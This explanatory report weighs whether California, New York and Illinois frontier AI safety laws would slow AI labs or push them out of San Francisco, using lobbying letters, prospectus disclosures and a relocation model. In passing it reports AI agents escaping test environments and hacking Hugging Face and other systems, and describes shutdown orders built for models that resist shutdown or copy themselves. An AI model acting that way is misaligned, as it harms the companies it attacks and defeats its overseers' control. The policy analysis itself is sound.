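# Would AI safety regulation cripple the industry or drive companies out of San Francisco? The arguments and the evidence

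## The rules at issue and the predictions made about them

Frontier AI regulation is the law governing developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. In the United States it is mostly state law, since California, New York and Illinois have passed general statutes and Congress has not. The dispute over these laws dates from 2024, when California's legislature passed an AI safety bill and the governor vetoed it. Opponents argue that such rules will slow the leading laboratories, burden startups and push companies out of California, especially San Francisco. Supporters reply that the duties fall on a few very rich firms, which can afford to comply and would gain little by moving.

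### Frontier models and San Francisco

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, trained with a very large amount of computing power. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs, and engineers measure the computing power used by counting arithmetic operations. The California and New York laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. This count is a convenient trigger for legal duties because a company knows it before anyone knows what the model can do, but it is only an indirect measure of danger. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025), an Associated Press story published by The Independent, reports that the drafters of California's law acknowledged the number was an imperfect starting point. A developer that finds a way to train with fewer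 operations could build an equally capable model and stay under the threshold.

The other threshold is revenue. The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a frontier model and takes in more than $500 million a year. A startup with little revenue that trains its own frontier model has lighter duties, and one that builds an app on someone else's model generally has none.

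San Francisco matters because OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have their headquarters there. Google and Meta are a short way south in Silicon Valley. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, described the state as "the epicenter of global AI innovation". Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counted 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in California. The Associated Press gave the same count in 2025 and added that all 32 would have to follow the new California law. That overstates the law's reach, because many leading AI companies have never trained a model anywhere near 10^26 operations.

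### The laws, and the bill that failed

| Measure | Main content | Status on December 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Public safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Similar duties, incident reports within 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Similar duties plus annual audits | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
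| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Rules for independent verifiers and auditors of AI | Signed September 2026 |
| SB 1047, California | Safety testing, outside audits, shutdown capability, liability | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Recommendations of November 2026, California | State standards, mandatory testing, shutdown orders, cap on automated AI research | Bills drafted, none passed |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the mildest of these measures that put duties on developers, and the only one now in force. It requires large developers to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk roughly as an event that kills or injures more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. Each company chooses its own standards, and the state holds it to what it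 published.

The law also requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's (2025) analysis of the bill. Few events qualify, because reportable incidents are those involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) summarized them. Advocates of stricter rules want to include break-ins by AI agents. Large developers must also send the state their assessments of the risk from models that they use only in-house. Those assessments and the incident reports are kept out of public records, according to the California Legislature's summary of the act. The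 law protects employees who disclose serious dangers from retaliation.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why SB 53 requires paperwork but leaves the safety measures to the companies. Lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by producing evidence. The companies hold most of the expertise, so they design the precautions and disclose the basis for them, and public bodies check the claims.

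The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. Jason Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry and counted liability among the provisions that its backers traded away. That omission matters for everything opponents predict about lawsuits, because SB 53 penalizes a company for failing to publish or report but creates no new liability for harm its model does. Existing law still applies, and in November 2026 California's attorney general used it to sue OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

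New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is similar but sets a shorter reporting deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. A company subject to all three laws would therefore file broadly similar documents in three states and pay for audits that only Illinois requires.

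California's two laws of September 2026 deal with AI auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies with enough technical skill to examine AI models for safety risks. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The laws are better read as creating a supply of qualified evaluators without requiring AI laboratories to hire them, although the headline of Richard Ramos's article, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests that audits are compulsory. Later the same month, Newsom asked state agencies how the law should change to require outside evaluators, which would have been unnecessary if the new laws already required them.

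SB 1047 would have gone well beyond all of these. Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It required their developers to test for catastrophic misuse, submit to outside audits and build in the ability to shut a model down completely. It also let the attorney general sue. If a violation caused harm or threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the penalty for a first violation could reach $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53, and larger models would face higher maximums.

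Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He warned in his veto message that it risked curtailing innovation (CalMatters, *California's 'Trump-Proofing' Likely Won't Include AI*, 2024), and he asked a group of experts for an alternative. SB 53 grew out of their advice. Wiener, who wrote both bills, said SB 53 put lighter reporting duties on startups to avoid hurting innovation.

### The proposals of November 2026

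Newsom returned to several of the vetoed ideas two years later. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The report came out on November 18 alongside the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

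Its best-known recommendation is the emergency shutdown order. Every large developer would need a tested plan for switching off its own models. Rob Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that independent evaluators would look for ways the plan could fail, such as a model that resists shutdown or copies itself elsewhere. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, campaigns for the plan, but his account is among the more detailed ones. If a developer could not or would not contain an imminent danger, the state could order the shutdown itself. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Turkish agency Anadolu, sets out the conditions. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans lose control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court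 to suspend it. The state would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift it when the danger passes. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that a model already running on outside servers is hard to switch off.

Independent testing would become compulsory. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed verifiers would test models against them throughout training, development and release. The verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings. State officials might assign the verifiers, because an auditor hired by a laboratory has reason to stay on good terms with it. The report proposes cutting the deadline for reporting most critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and Wiblin adds that a loss of control would count as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt.

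The most novel recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input and the successor does the same. Large developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Much would depend on definitions, because a company could relabel automated research as something else. Wiblin urges the drafters to close that loophole.

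It is still unclear whether the bills will apply to startups. Newsom's press office promised "baseline standards for all AI developers", but Anadolu and Wiblin both describe duties on major developers only. If the bills keep the $500 million revenue threshold, they will exempt most startups, as most of SB 53 does. If they cover all developers, supporters of an exemption for small firms will have to make their case again.

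None of this is law. In late November, Newsom said he wanted lawmakers to act within 30 days, before he leaves office. On December 1 he said that four legislators, whom he did not name, had drafted bills, and that he would issue an executive order the following week so agencies could start the administrative work, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). McNerney has proposed a bill on standards and safety evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed one on the pace of AI development. In October, Becker had also announced a Frontier AI Safety Act, which would make major developers devote a set share of their research to safety and have outsiders verify it, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

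The calendar makes passage under Newsom unlikely. The legislature returns on December 7 for an organizing session of about two hours, then recesses until January 4, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, told KALW (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026) that he expected the matter to go to the new governor and that every bill left over from the old session had died on November 30. Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Wiblin observes that Becerra did not mention the cap on automated research.

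Even if lawmakers vote quickly, a law may not take effect quickly. A bill that passes in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers can make a bill take effect on signature by declaring it urgent, which requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. According to Wiblin, a law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. CalMatters reported that such a law could take effect immediately, but Wiblin's account fits the state constitution better. Companies considering a move are therefore responding to proposals whose content and effective date are both uncertain.

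Federal policy adds to the uncertainty. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for national AI standards and told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). His stated reason was that excessive state regulation stifles the industry. But an executive order cannot strike down a state statute; only an act of Congress or a court ruling can. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may now move faster than Congress.

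### Three predictions

In 2024, Newsom said SB 1047 risked curtailing innovation. This could refer to at least three different events, and people on both sides of the debate often argue about one while appearing to answer a claim about another.

The prediction that the leading laboratories will slow down concerns their releases, research spending and the size of their training runs, compared with what they would have done without the rules. How plausible it is depends on the rule. SB 53 gives the state no power to hold back a model, so any delay would have to come from the staff time it takes up or from added caution. SB 1047 would have required testing before a release and exposed companies to the threat of lawsuits. The proposed cap on automated research is meant to slow laboratories down, which Wiblin considers its chief merit, so he would count a slowdown as success while opponents would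 count it as the damage they predicted. Several industry leaders also endorsed a call for a slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September 2026, so a slower pace after that date would not by itself show that regulation was the cause.

The claim that startups will suffer is a separate one, because the laws don't bind most startups. Under SB 53, a startup has direct duties only if it has trained a frontier model. Other startups could be harmed only indirectly, for example if a large developer raised its prices, or withheld a model they build on, for fear of being sued. Startups might gain if a rule burdened only their biggest competitors.

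The last prediction is that companies will leave, which is in tension with the prediction that the rules will cripple them. A laboratory that escaped a California law by moving to Texas could continue its work unhindered. San Francisco would lose jobs and tax revenue, but the AI industry as a whole would be barely affected. A rule can cripple only a company that cannot easily escape it. An opponent can hold both views by arguing that mobile firms will leave and others will struggle, but then needs evidence for each claim.

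### Four meanings of "leave"

Reincorporation is the easiest kind of departure. A company changes the state whose corporate law governs its internal affairs, such as shareholder rights, without moving staff or offices. This would do little to avoid SB 53, because the law's duties depend on a company's computing power and revenue, regardless of where it is incorporated. OpenAI and Anthropic are already Delaware corporations.

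When a company moves its headquarters, its official address changes and its top executives usually move too, but thousands of engineers may stay behind. A headquarters move is therefore weak evidence that a city has lost an industry. The city loses much more when the staff move, because salaries, spending and the exchange of ideas between neighboring firms go with them. Moving staff is also the slowest form of exit, and Wiblin doubts that a laboratory could get all its researchers out of California within months.

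A company that withholds products keeps its offices but doesn't sell a model in the state, or releases it there late or with features missing. This hurts customers, but San Francisco might not lose any jobs. A company can start or stop withholding products overnight.

These forms of leaving also differ in how much regulation they avoid. California can, with some limits, apply its rules to firms that do business in the state, wherever they are based, so a laboratory that moved to Austin but kept selling to Californians could still owe the state its reports. A laboratory that stayed in San Francisco but stopped selling to Californians would also remain subject to the rules, because SB 53 covers risks from models that a company uses internally. To avoid the law entirely, a company would probably have to both move its work out of the state and give up the California market. It could instead sue,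 arguing that California is regulating beyond its borders, which is one of the challenges Wiblin expects to the new proposals.

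## What companies, investors and officials have said

Most of the evidence for these predictions consists of statements by people with a stake in the rules. The statements have some value because a company's managers know its costs and plans better than outsiders do. But someone who writes a lobbying letter loses little if its prediction turns out wrong. Economists call such messages "cheap talk". A company that would never leave San Francisco can send lawmakers the same warning as one that has already rented offices in Austin. A statement deserves more weight if it contains a figure that others can check, or if the speaker would lose something by being wrong.

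### The letters against SB 1047

OpenAI made the best-known prediction of an exodus. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Wiener on August 21, 2024, that SB 1047 would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon did not estimate how many people would leave or what the bill would cost, and he did not say that OpenAI itself might move. He also did not explain why duties on developers would make engineers leave. They would have a reason to do so only if the bill first led local companies to hire less, pay less or offer less interesting work.

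Most of Kwon's letter is about whether the federal government or the states should write the rules. He argued that the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is a national security matter, and that states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understand it. He therefore objected to enforcement by California's attorney general and a new state board. He accepted that states could legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring. He did not criticize the bill's safety tests, outside audits, shutdown requirement or penalties, although the penalties would have been the most obvious source of extra cost.

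Kwon quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who saw a real risk that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". Neither step would move engineers out of San Francisco, so Kwon's prediction went further than the warning he cited for it. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, and other members of the state's delegation warned that the bill could stifle innovation. The delegation urged Newsom to veto it if it passed unchanged.

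Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI startups in its portfolio, objected to the thresholds, arguing that more startups would cross the $100 million line as training grew more expensive. Founders organized by Y Combinator, which funds very young companies, objected to holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models. These arguments are easier to assess than Kwon's because the firm and the founders each identified a provision and explained how it would do harm. The threshold argument is also a forecast, and its accuracy depends on how many startups ever spend $100 million training a single model.

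The statements from OpenAI, Pelosi, the delegation and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, are not fully independent, because they partly rest on the same argument. OpenAI's Kwon cited Lofgren, Pelosi and the delegation. Pelosi and the delegation had in turn cited an op-ed by Li, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill and drew on anonymous sources among its backers. Li argued that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. The blog calls that claim false, and the bill did limit the requirement to models under the developer's control. The blog also points out that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz, though her stake does not make her wrong.

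### Newsom's veto message

Newsom's reasons differed from the industry's. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" while curtailing useful innovation. He did not estimate in that passage how much innovation the bill might curtail.

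Taken at face value, this is an argument for regulating more companies, including the startups that investors wanted to protect. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anyone sincerely held this view, since opponents had demanded an exemption for small developers and supporters had gladly offered one. The blog attributes the veto to Newsom's wealthy allies in Silicon Valley, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to fight the 2021 attempt to recall him. This evidence is weak because it comes from the losing side, and a donation made three years earlier does not establish a motive.

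A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same focus on the largest models. This suggests that he did not hold the objection firmly, so the veto message is poor evidence that such rules do economic damage. *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he was presenting his new proposals in Washington as a template for federal law. The newspaper calls him a likely presidential contender in 2028, so he had political reasons for his position that year too.

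### The supporters' replies

Wiener answered Kwon at once, saying that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Kwon did object to the provision for state enforcement, but not to anything the laboratories would have to do. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. He added that leaving California would be pointless because the bill covered any company doing business there.

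Wiener's main argument was that SB 1047 asked large laboratories only to keep their existing promise to test their models for catastrophic risks. If so, the extra cost of testing should be small. But a legal duty is more expensive than a promise even when the work is identical, because a company can reinterpret or quietly drop its own promise, whereas failing to test under SB 1047 could have led to a lawsuit and a penalty in the millions. Wiener's argument therefore answers the claim that the duties were impractical, but not a company's worry about being sued.

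Anthropic changed its position during the debate. In a July 2024 letter it asked for amendments, chiefly so that the state would punish developers for harm instead of policing their precautions in advance. Lawmakers partly met these requests. In an August letter the company told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Astral Codex Ten counts this as support, which slightly overstates the company's position. The two letters show that the details of enforcement could change a regulated company's view of a bill.

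The following year Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, made an argument similar to Wiener's. In the New York State Senate's *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible* (2025), they pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and many other developers had signed the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI, which contains safety duties like those in the Act. They said this proved that claims that such duties were impossible to meet had always been "a lie".

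The signatures show that large developers thought the duties feasible, but they are weaker evidence about cost. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. A developer that wants European customers must comply with the act anyway, so it may sign the code because other ways of showing compliance are worse. Meta declined to sign and said the code created legal uncertainty. The comparison still weakens the prediction that similar duties in New York or California would be ruinous, because the companies that signed have already taken on much of the work.

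### The fight over the RAISE Act

The dispute moved to New York in 2025, where the loudest opposition came from investors. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had spent at least $300,000 opposing AI regulation in the state. The group signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and bought over $100,000 of digital ads. Its Google ads against the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times, and some of its ads on X warned that "overregulation could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs".

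The claim of thousands of lost jobs contains one of the few numbers in these campaigns, and it is hard to reconcile with the bill. The version then awaiting the governor's signature applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Few companies in the world had spent that much, and most were based in California. Thousands of New Yorkers could lose their jobs only if the bill indirectly hurt companies it did not regulate. The group did not respond to Transformer's repeated requests for comment.

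Bores told Transformer that he had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies the bill would affect. Some engaged with the text in detail. Others gave no comments and later spent heavily to defeat the bill, he said, singling out Californian venture capital groups. Bores is not neutral, but his account fits the pattern of 2024, when investors in startups fought harder than some of the developers that the law would bind. Investors may do so because they hold shares in many companies that might one day cross a regulatory threshold, or because they expect stricter laws to follow the first. They could oppose the RAISE Act for either reason without believing that it would do much damage itself.

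Trade associations, including the Chamber of Progress, asked Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. The Chamber of Progress complained that the bill had no clear rationale or demonstrated urgency. This objection concerns the bill's benefits rather than its costs. Hochul signed the bill after negotiating changes. The version Transformer described set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the final law cut both by 90%.

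### From opposition to counterproposals

The leading laboratories softened their positions over the same period. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, citing the lessons of SB 1047, but said it still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. Kwon had cited the same preference as a reason to oppose SB 1047, so a preference for federal law does not determine a company's view of a particular state bill.

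Officials began asking for stronger rules after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener said it had been a mistake to settle for the narrower law. After Newsom ordered recommendations for stronger rules in September, OpenAI and Anthropic sent him detailed proposals, which the Russian technology site iXBT compared in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026).

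Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted independent evaluation and wider reporting of incidents, including cases in which a model gets around its safeguards or exceeds the authority it was given. On October 15, Anthropic proposed that developers publish risk reports at least every six months. The reports would cover internal models that are much more capable than the public ones. Evaluators would have access to the strongest models and confidential company information, and a common fund run by the state would pay them so that no laboratory hired its own examiner. On October 20, OpenAI called for a yearly audit of whether each company follows its published rules and legal obligations. Separate technical evaluations would take place when serious risks arose during training, testing or internal use.

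OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how to stop a dangerous model. OpenAI favored requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat appears. It wanted to divide the duty among developers, cloud providers and the businesses that deploy models, based on the operations each controls. Anthropic proposed that the attorney general ask a court to suspend a model temporarily, once independent evaluators had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. The suspension could cover release, internal use or further development.

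These were large concessions by the standards of 2024, when OpenAI opposed any state enforcement of frontier safety rules. They were also a form of bargaining, because companies could no longer assume that opposition would preserve the existing law and so had good reason to argue for the version they disliked least.

Many founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week that October welcomed the Trump administration's preference for letting the industry regulate itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Speakers at one crowded event said the policy would raise profits for companies that build AI for defense and security. A venture capital researcher there said federal defense spending was $1 trillion, including $13.5 billion for autonomous systems and AI. Speakers on another panel, part of a series of gatherings organized by Andreessen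 Horowitz, praised the government's support for the industry.

This enthusiasm is weak evidence of how California's laws affect the industry. The speakers were praising federal policy, and some of them were hoping for federal contracts. They spoke in San Francisco, nine months after SB 53 took effect. The same article quotes people in the field who disagreed, including David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior position on OpenAI's safety team. He said that the voluntary safety pact between the White House and six technology companies was "no substitute for hard law". OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that pact in September, a few weeks before they proposed binding rules to California.

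### Reactions to the November 2026 proposals

Responding to Newsom's new recommendations, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see progress on issues such as the independent evaluation of models. His statement did not address the state's power to order a shutdown or to cap automated research. The article, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, includes no comment from OpenAI or any other developer.

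Newsom's proposals go further than Anthropic's in both areas. Anthropic would have the attorney general go to court before a model is stopped, whereas under the state's plan a court would review an order to stop a model only afterwards. The developer would then bear the cost of any delay, including sales lost to a mistaken order. The state's report also recommends a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a public computing service.

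Most of the praise the governor's office collected came from groups that campaign for AI safety or work on auditing. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) lists among them AVERI, a nonprofit devoted to outside audits of frontier AI, and the Secure AI Project. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, although the state's summary describes a power to cap it. Groups that work on auditing have an interest in making audits compulsory, just as developers have an interest in keeping them cheap. None of the supporters in that article estimated the cost of the proposals.

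### What Anthropic told investors

A share prospectus is a useful check on lobbying letters because the penalties for misleading readers are much heavier. In the United States, investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A willful falsehood is a crime. But companies protect themselves by disclosing every risk they can think of, so a risk's appearance in the document does not show that managers consider it likely.

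Anthropic's prospectus, published on October 26, 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story. The company told investors that AI laws are changing quickly across jurisdictions, which creates uncertainty about developing, releasing and selling its products, according to the summary in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any frontier laboratory could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business, even if its own models were not involved. Neither warning singles out California or mentions moving.

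By contrast, Anthropic described its conflict with the federal government in detail. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump directed federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic told investors that the federal dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra contractual protection.

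In its prospectus, Anthropic also warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. The company faced this exposure under existing law in California, which had rejected SB 1047's liability provisions. A new liability rule could increase that exposure or make lawsuits easier to win, but developers already have to consider the risk of ruinous claims.

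One of the November proposals, a cap on automated research, would restrict the recursive self-improvement that is central to Anthropic's business plan. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the commentator thezvi, reports that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement. It also concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and that the company plays down to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety. If that reading is correct, the cap is the recommendation most likely to provoke serious opposition. A law that bound only laboratories in California would put Anthropic at the disadvantage it described to investors.

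The comparison with Kwon's letter is limited because Anthropic had been friendlier to regulation than OpenAI, and the laws in force in October 2026 were much milder than SB 1047. OpenAI's reported talk in 2025 of leaving California was about the state's scrutiny of its corporate restructuring rather than safety regulation.

### Why large laboratories support some rules

The simplest explanation for the laboratories' support is that they can afford the rules. Thezvi puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at about $131 billion in June 2026 and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate the company takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, about every eight minutes, so its endorsement of the law is unsurprising. These figures don't measure the cost of a delayed release, which could be far larger than the cost of paperwork.

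Critics suspect that companies that support regulation want to keep competitors out. A rule with a high fixed cost hurts a small company more than a large one, so a dominant company may welcome it. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, and many opponents of SB 1047 described the bill in these terms. Astral Codex Ten replies that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, and that Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI were the only big developers to support it. This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but one company could still have hoped to gain at the expense of the others.

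The scope of the laws is better evidence, because a rule can't burden a rival that it exempts. Anthropic's own proposal for a transparency law covered only established frontier developers, so as to spare startups. A company trying to keep newcomers out would have wanted the law to cover startups, and might have favored the RAISE Act's original threshold, which was based on training costs rather than revenue. Transformer noted that this threshold would probably have covered Safe Superintelligence, a lab with no revenue founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Such a company escapes most of the duties under SB 53's revenue test.

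A laboratory could still gain from rules that bind its large competitors. Anthropic had already committed to accepting outside evaluators inside the company, so a law requiring them everywhere would cost it less than it would cost an unprepared competitor. OpenAI's proposal to share shutdown duties with cloud providers and deployers would shift some of the expense to other businesses, but it has a sound technical basis, because a developer cannot always switch off copies of its model that run on someone else's computers.

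AI companies may also want their competitors regulated because, as Anthropic told investors, an accident at one laboratory could bring severe restrictions on all of them. Anthropic's support for common rules is consistent with both this concern and a wish for commercial advantage, and its public statements are not enough to tell the two motives apart. Either motive makes it less likely that SB 53 will drive Anthropic out of California, because a company that finds a rule cheap to follow, or gains when its competitors must follow it, has little reason to leave over it.

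## Economic reasoning about who pays and who would move

A company that dislikes a state's rule can comply, sue, stop selling there or move away, and it has reason to move only if that is the cheapest course. The main comparison fits in a short inequality. Let C stand for the yearly compliance cost, which includes staff time, audits and any profit lost to delay. Part of that cost may follow the company to its new home, because a state can also apply its law to outsiders who sell there, and r stands for the share that follows. Moving therefore saves (1 − r) × C a year. In exchange the company loses A, the yearly advantage of its present location, such as easy hiring and nearby investors. It also pays M, the one-time cost of the move, which it can spread over the T years in which it expects to benefit. The company moves if

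(1 − r) × C > A + M ÷ T

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on r. Suppose a rule costs a laboratory $400 million a year. Its San Francisco location is worth $150 million a year, and moving would cost a one-time $500 million, or $50 million a year spread over ten years. Leaving would therefore cost $200 million a year.

| | Law follows sales (r = 0.95) | Law follows the place of work (r = 0.05) |
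|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost the move escapes | $20 million | $380 million |
| Yearly cost of leaving | $200 million | $200 million |
| Decision | Stay | Leave |
| Compliance cost at which leaving would pay | $4 billion | About $211 million |

The rule costs the same in both columns, but the laboratory leaves only when the rule is based on where the work is done. A law based on where the company sells would have to cost about 19 times as much as one based on where it works before this company would leave.

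Real decisions involve factors this example leaves out, and most of them favor staying. A move saves money only if the new state has no similar rule, and New York and Illinois have both passed one. A company that expects Congress or a new governor to change the rule soon must also spread the moving cost over only a few years. If T is two years in the example, leaving costs $400 million a year, and the laboratory stays even when r is 0.05.

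New companies are the exception because a founder has no offices to give up and no staff to move, so M is close to zero. A burdensome rule could lead founders to start companies elsewhere before it drove out existing ones, and a count of departures would not include that loss. SB 53's revenue threshold weakens this effect, because a founder would face the heaviest duties only after the company had grown very large.

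### Testing Wiener's reply

Fortune (2024) reported that Senator Wiener dismissed the idea of companies fleeing California as a "tired argument" because SB 1047 would still apply to them if they left. In terms of the inequality, he was claiming that r was close to 1. If he was right, even a very expensive bill would have given companies little reason to move.

That is a good answer for any laboratory that wants Californian customers. Few companies would stop selling in a state with more than a tenth of the country's population to avoid safety tests.

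Wiener's point is a less complete answer to Kwon's letter, which predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs, rather than companies, would leave. An engineer who changes jobs leaves the old employer's legal duties behind. But the new employer would have an advantage to offer only if it were also free of the rule, and a bill that covered every large laboratory selling in California would have left few such employers in the United States. Wiener's point does not address the other possibility, that the bill would lead local companies to hire less, because legal reach does not affect the size of C.

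### How far the law reaches

The wording of SB 53 is broader than Wiener's description of SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a frontier developer as any person who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. The definition does not mention offices or customers in California, so read literally it covers a Texas laboratory that has never sold anything to a Californian. California courts would probably read it more narrowly, since they presume that the legislature does not mean to regulate conduct wholly outside the state unless it clearly says so. A laboratory with many Californian customers could not rely on that presumption for the models it sells them.

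SB 53 also blocks some cheaper ways to avoid regulation. Its revenue test combines a developer with its affiliates, meaning the companies that control it or that it controls, so a laboratory cannot escape by moving its research into a subsidiary with no sales. The test does not exclude revenue earned outside California, so withdrawing from the state would not bring a large company under $500 million unless most of its sales were there. The act also bars cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore cannot be stricter than Palo Alto, and a company moving to avoid such rules would have to leave the state.

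The federal constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court upheld a California law that forbids the sale of pork from pigs kept in very cramped conditions, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs. The Court rejected the pork industry's argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control conduct in other states.

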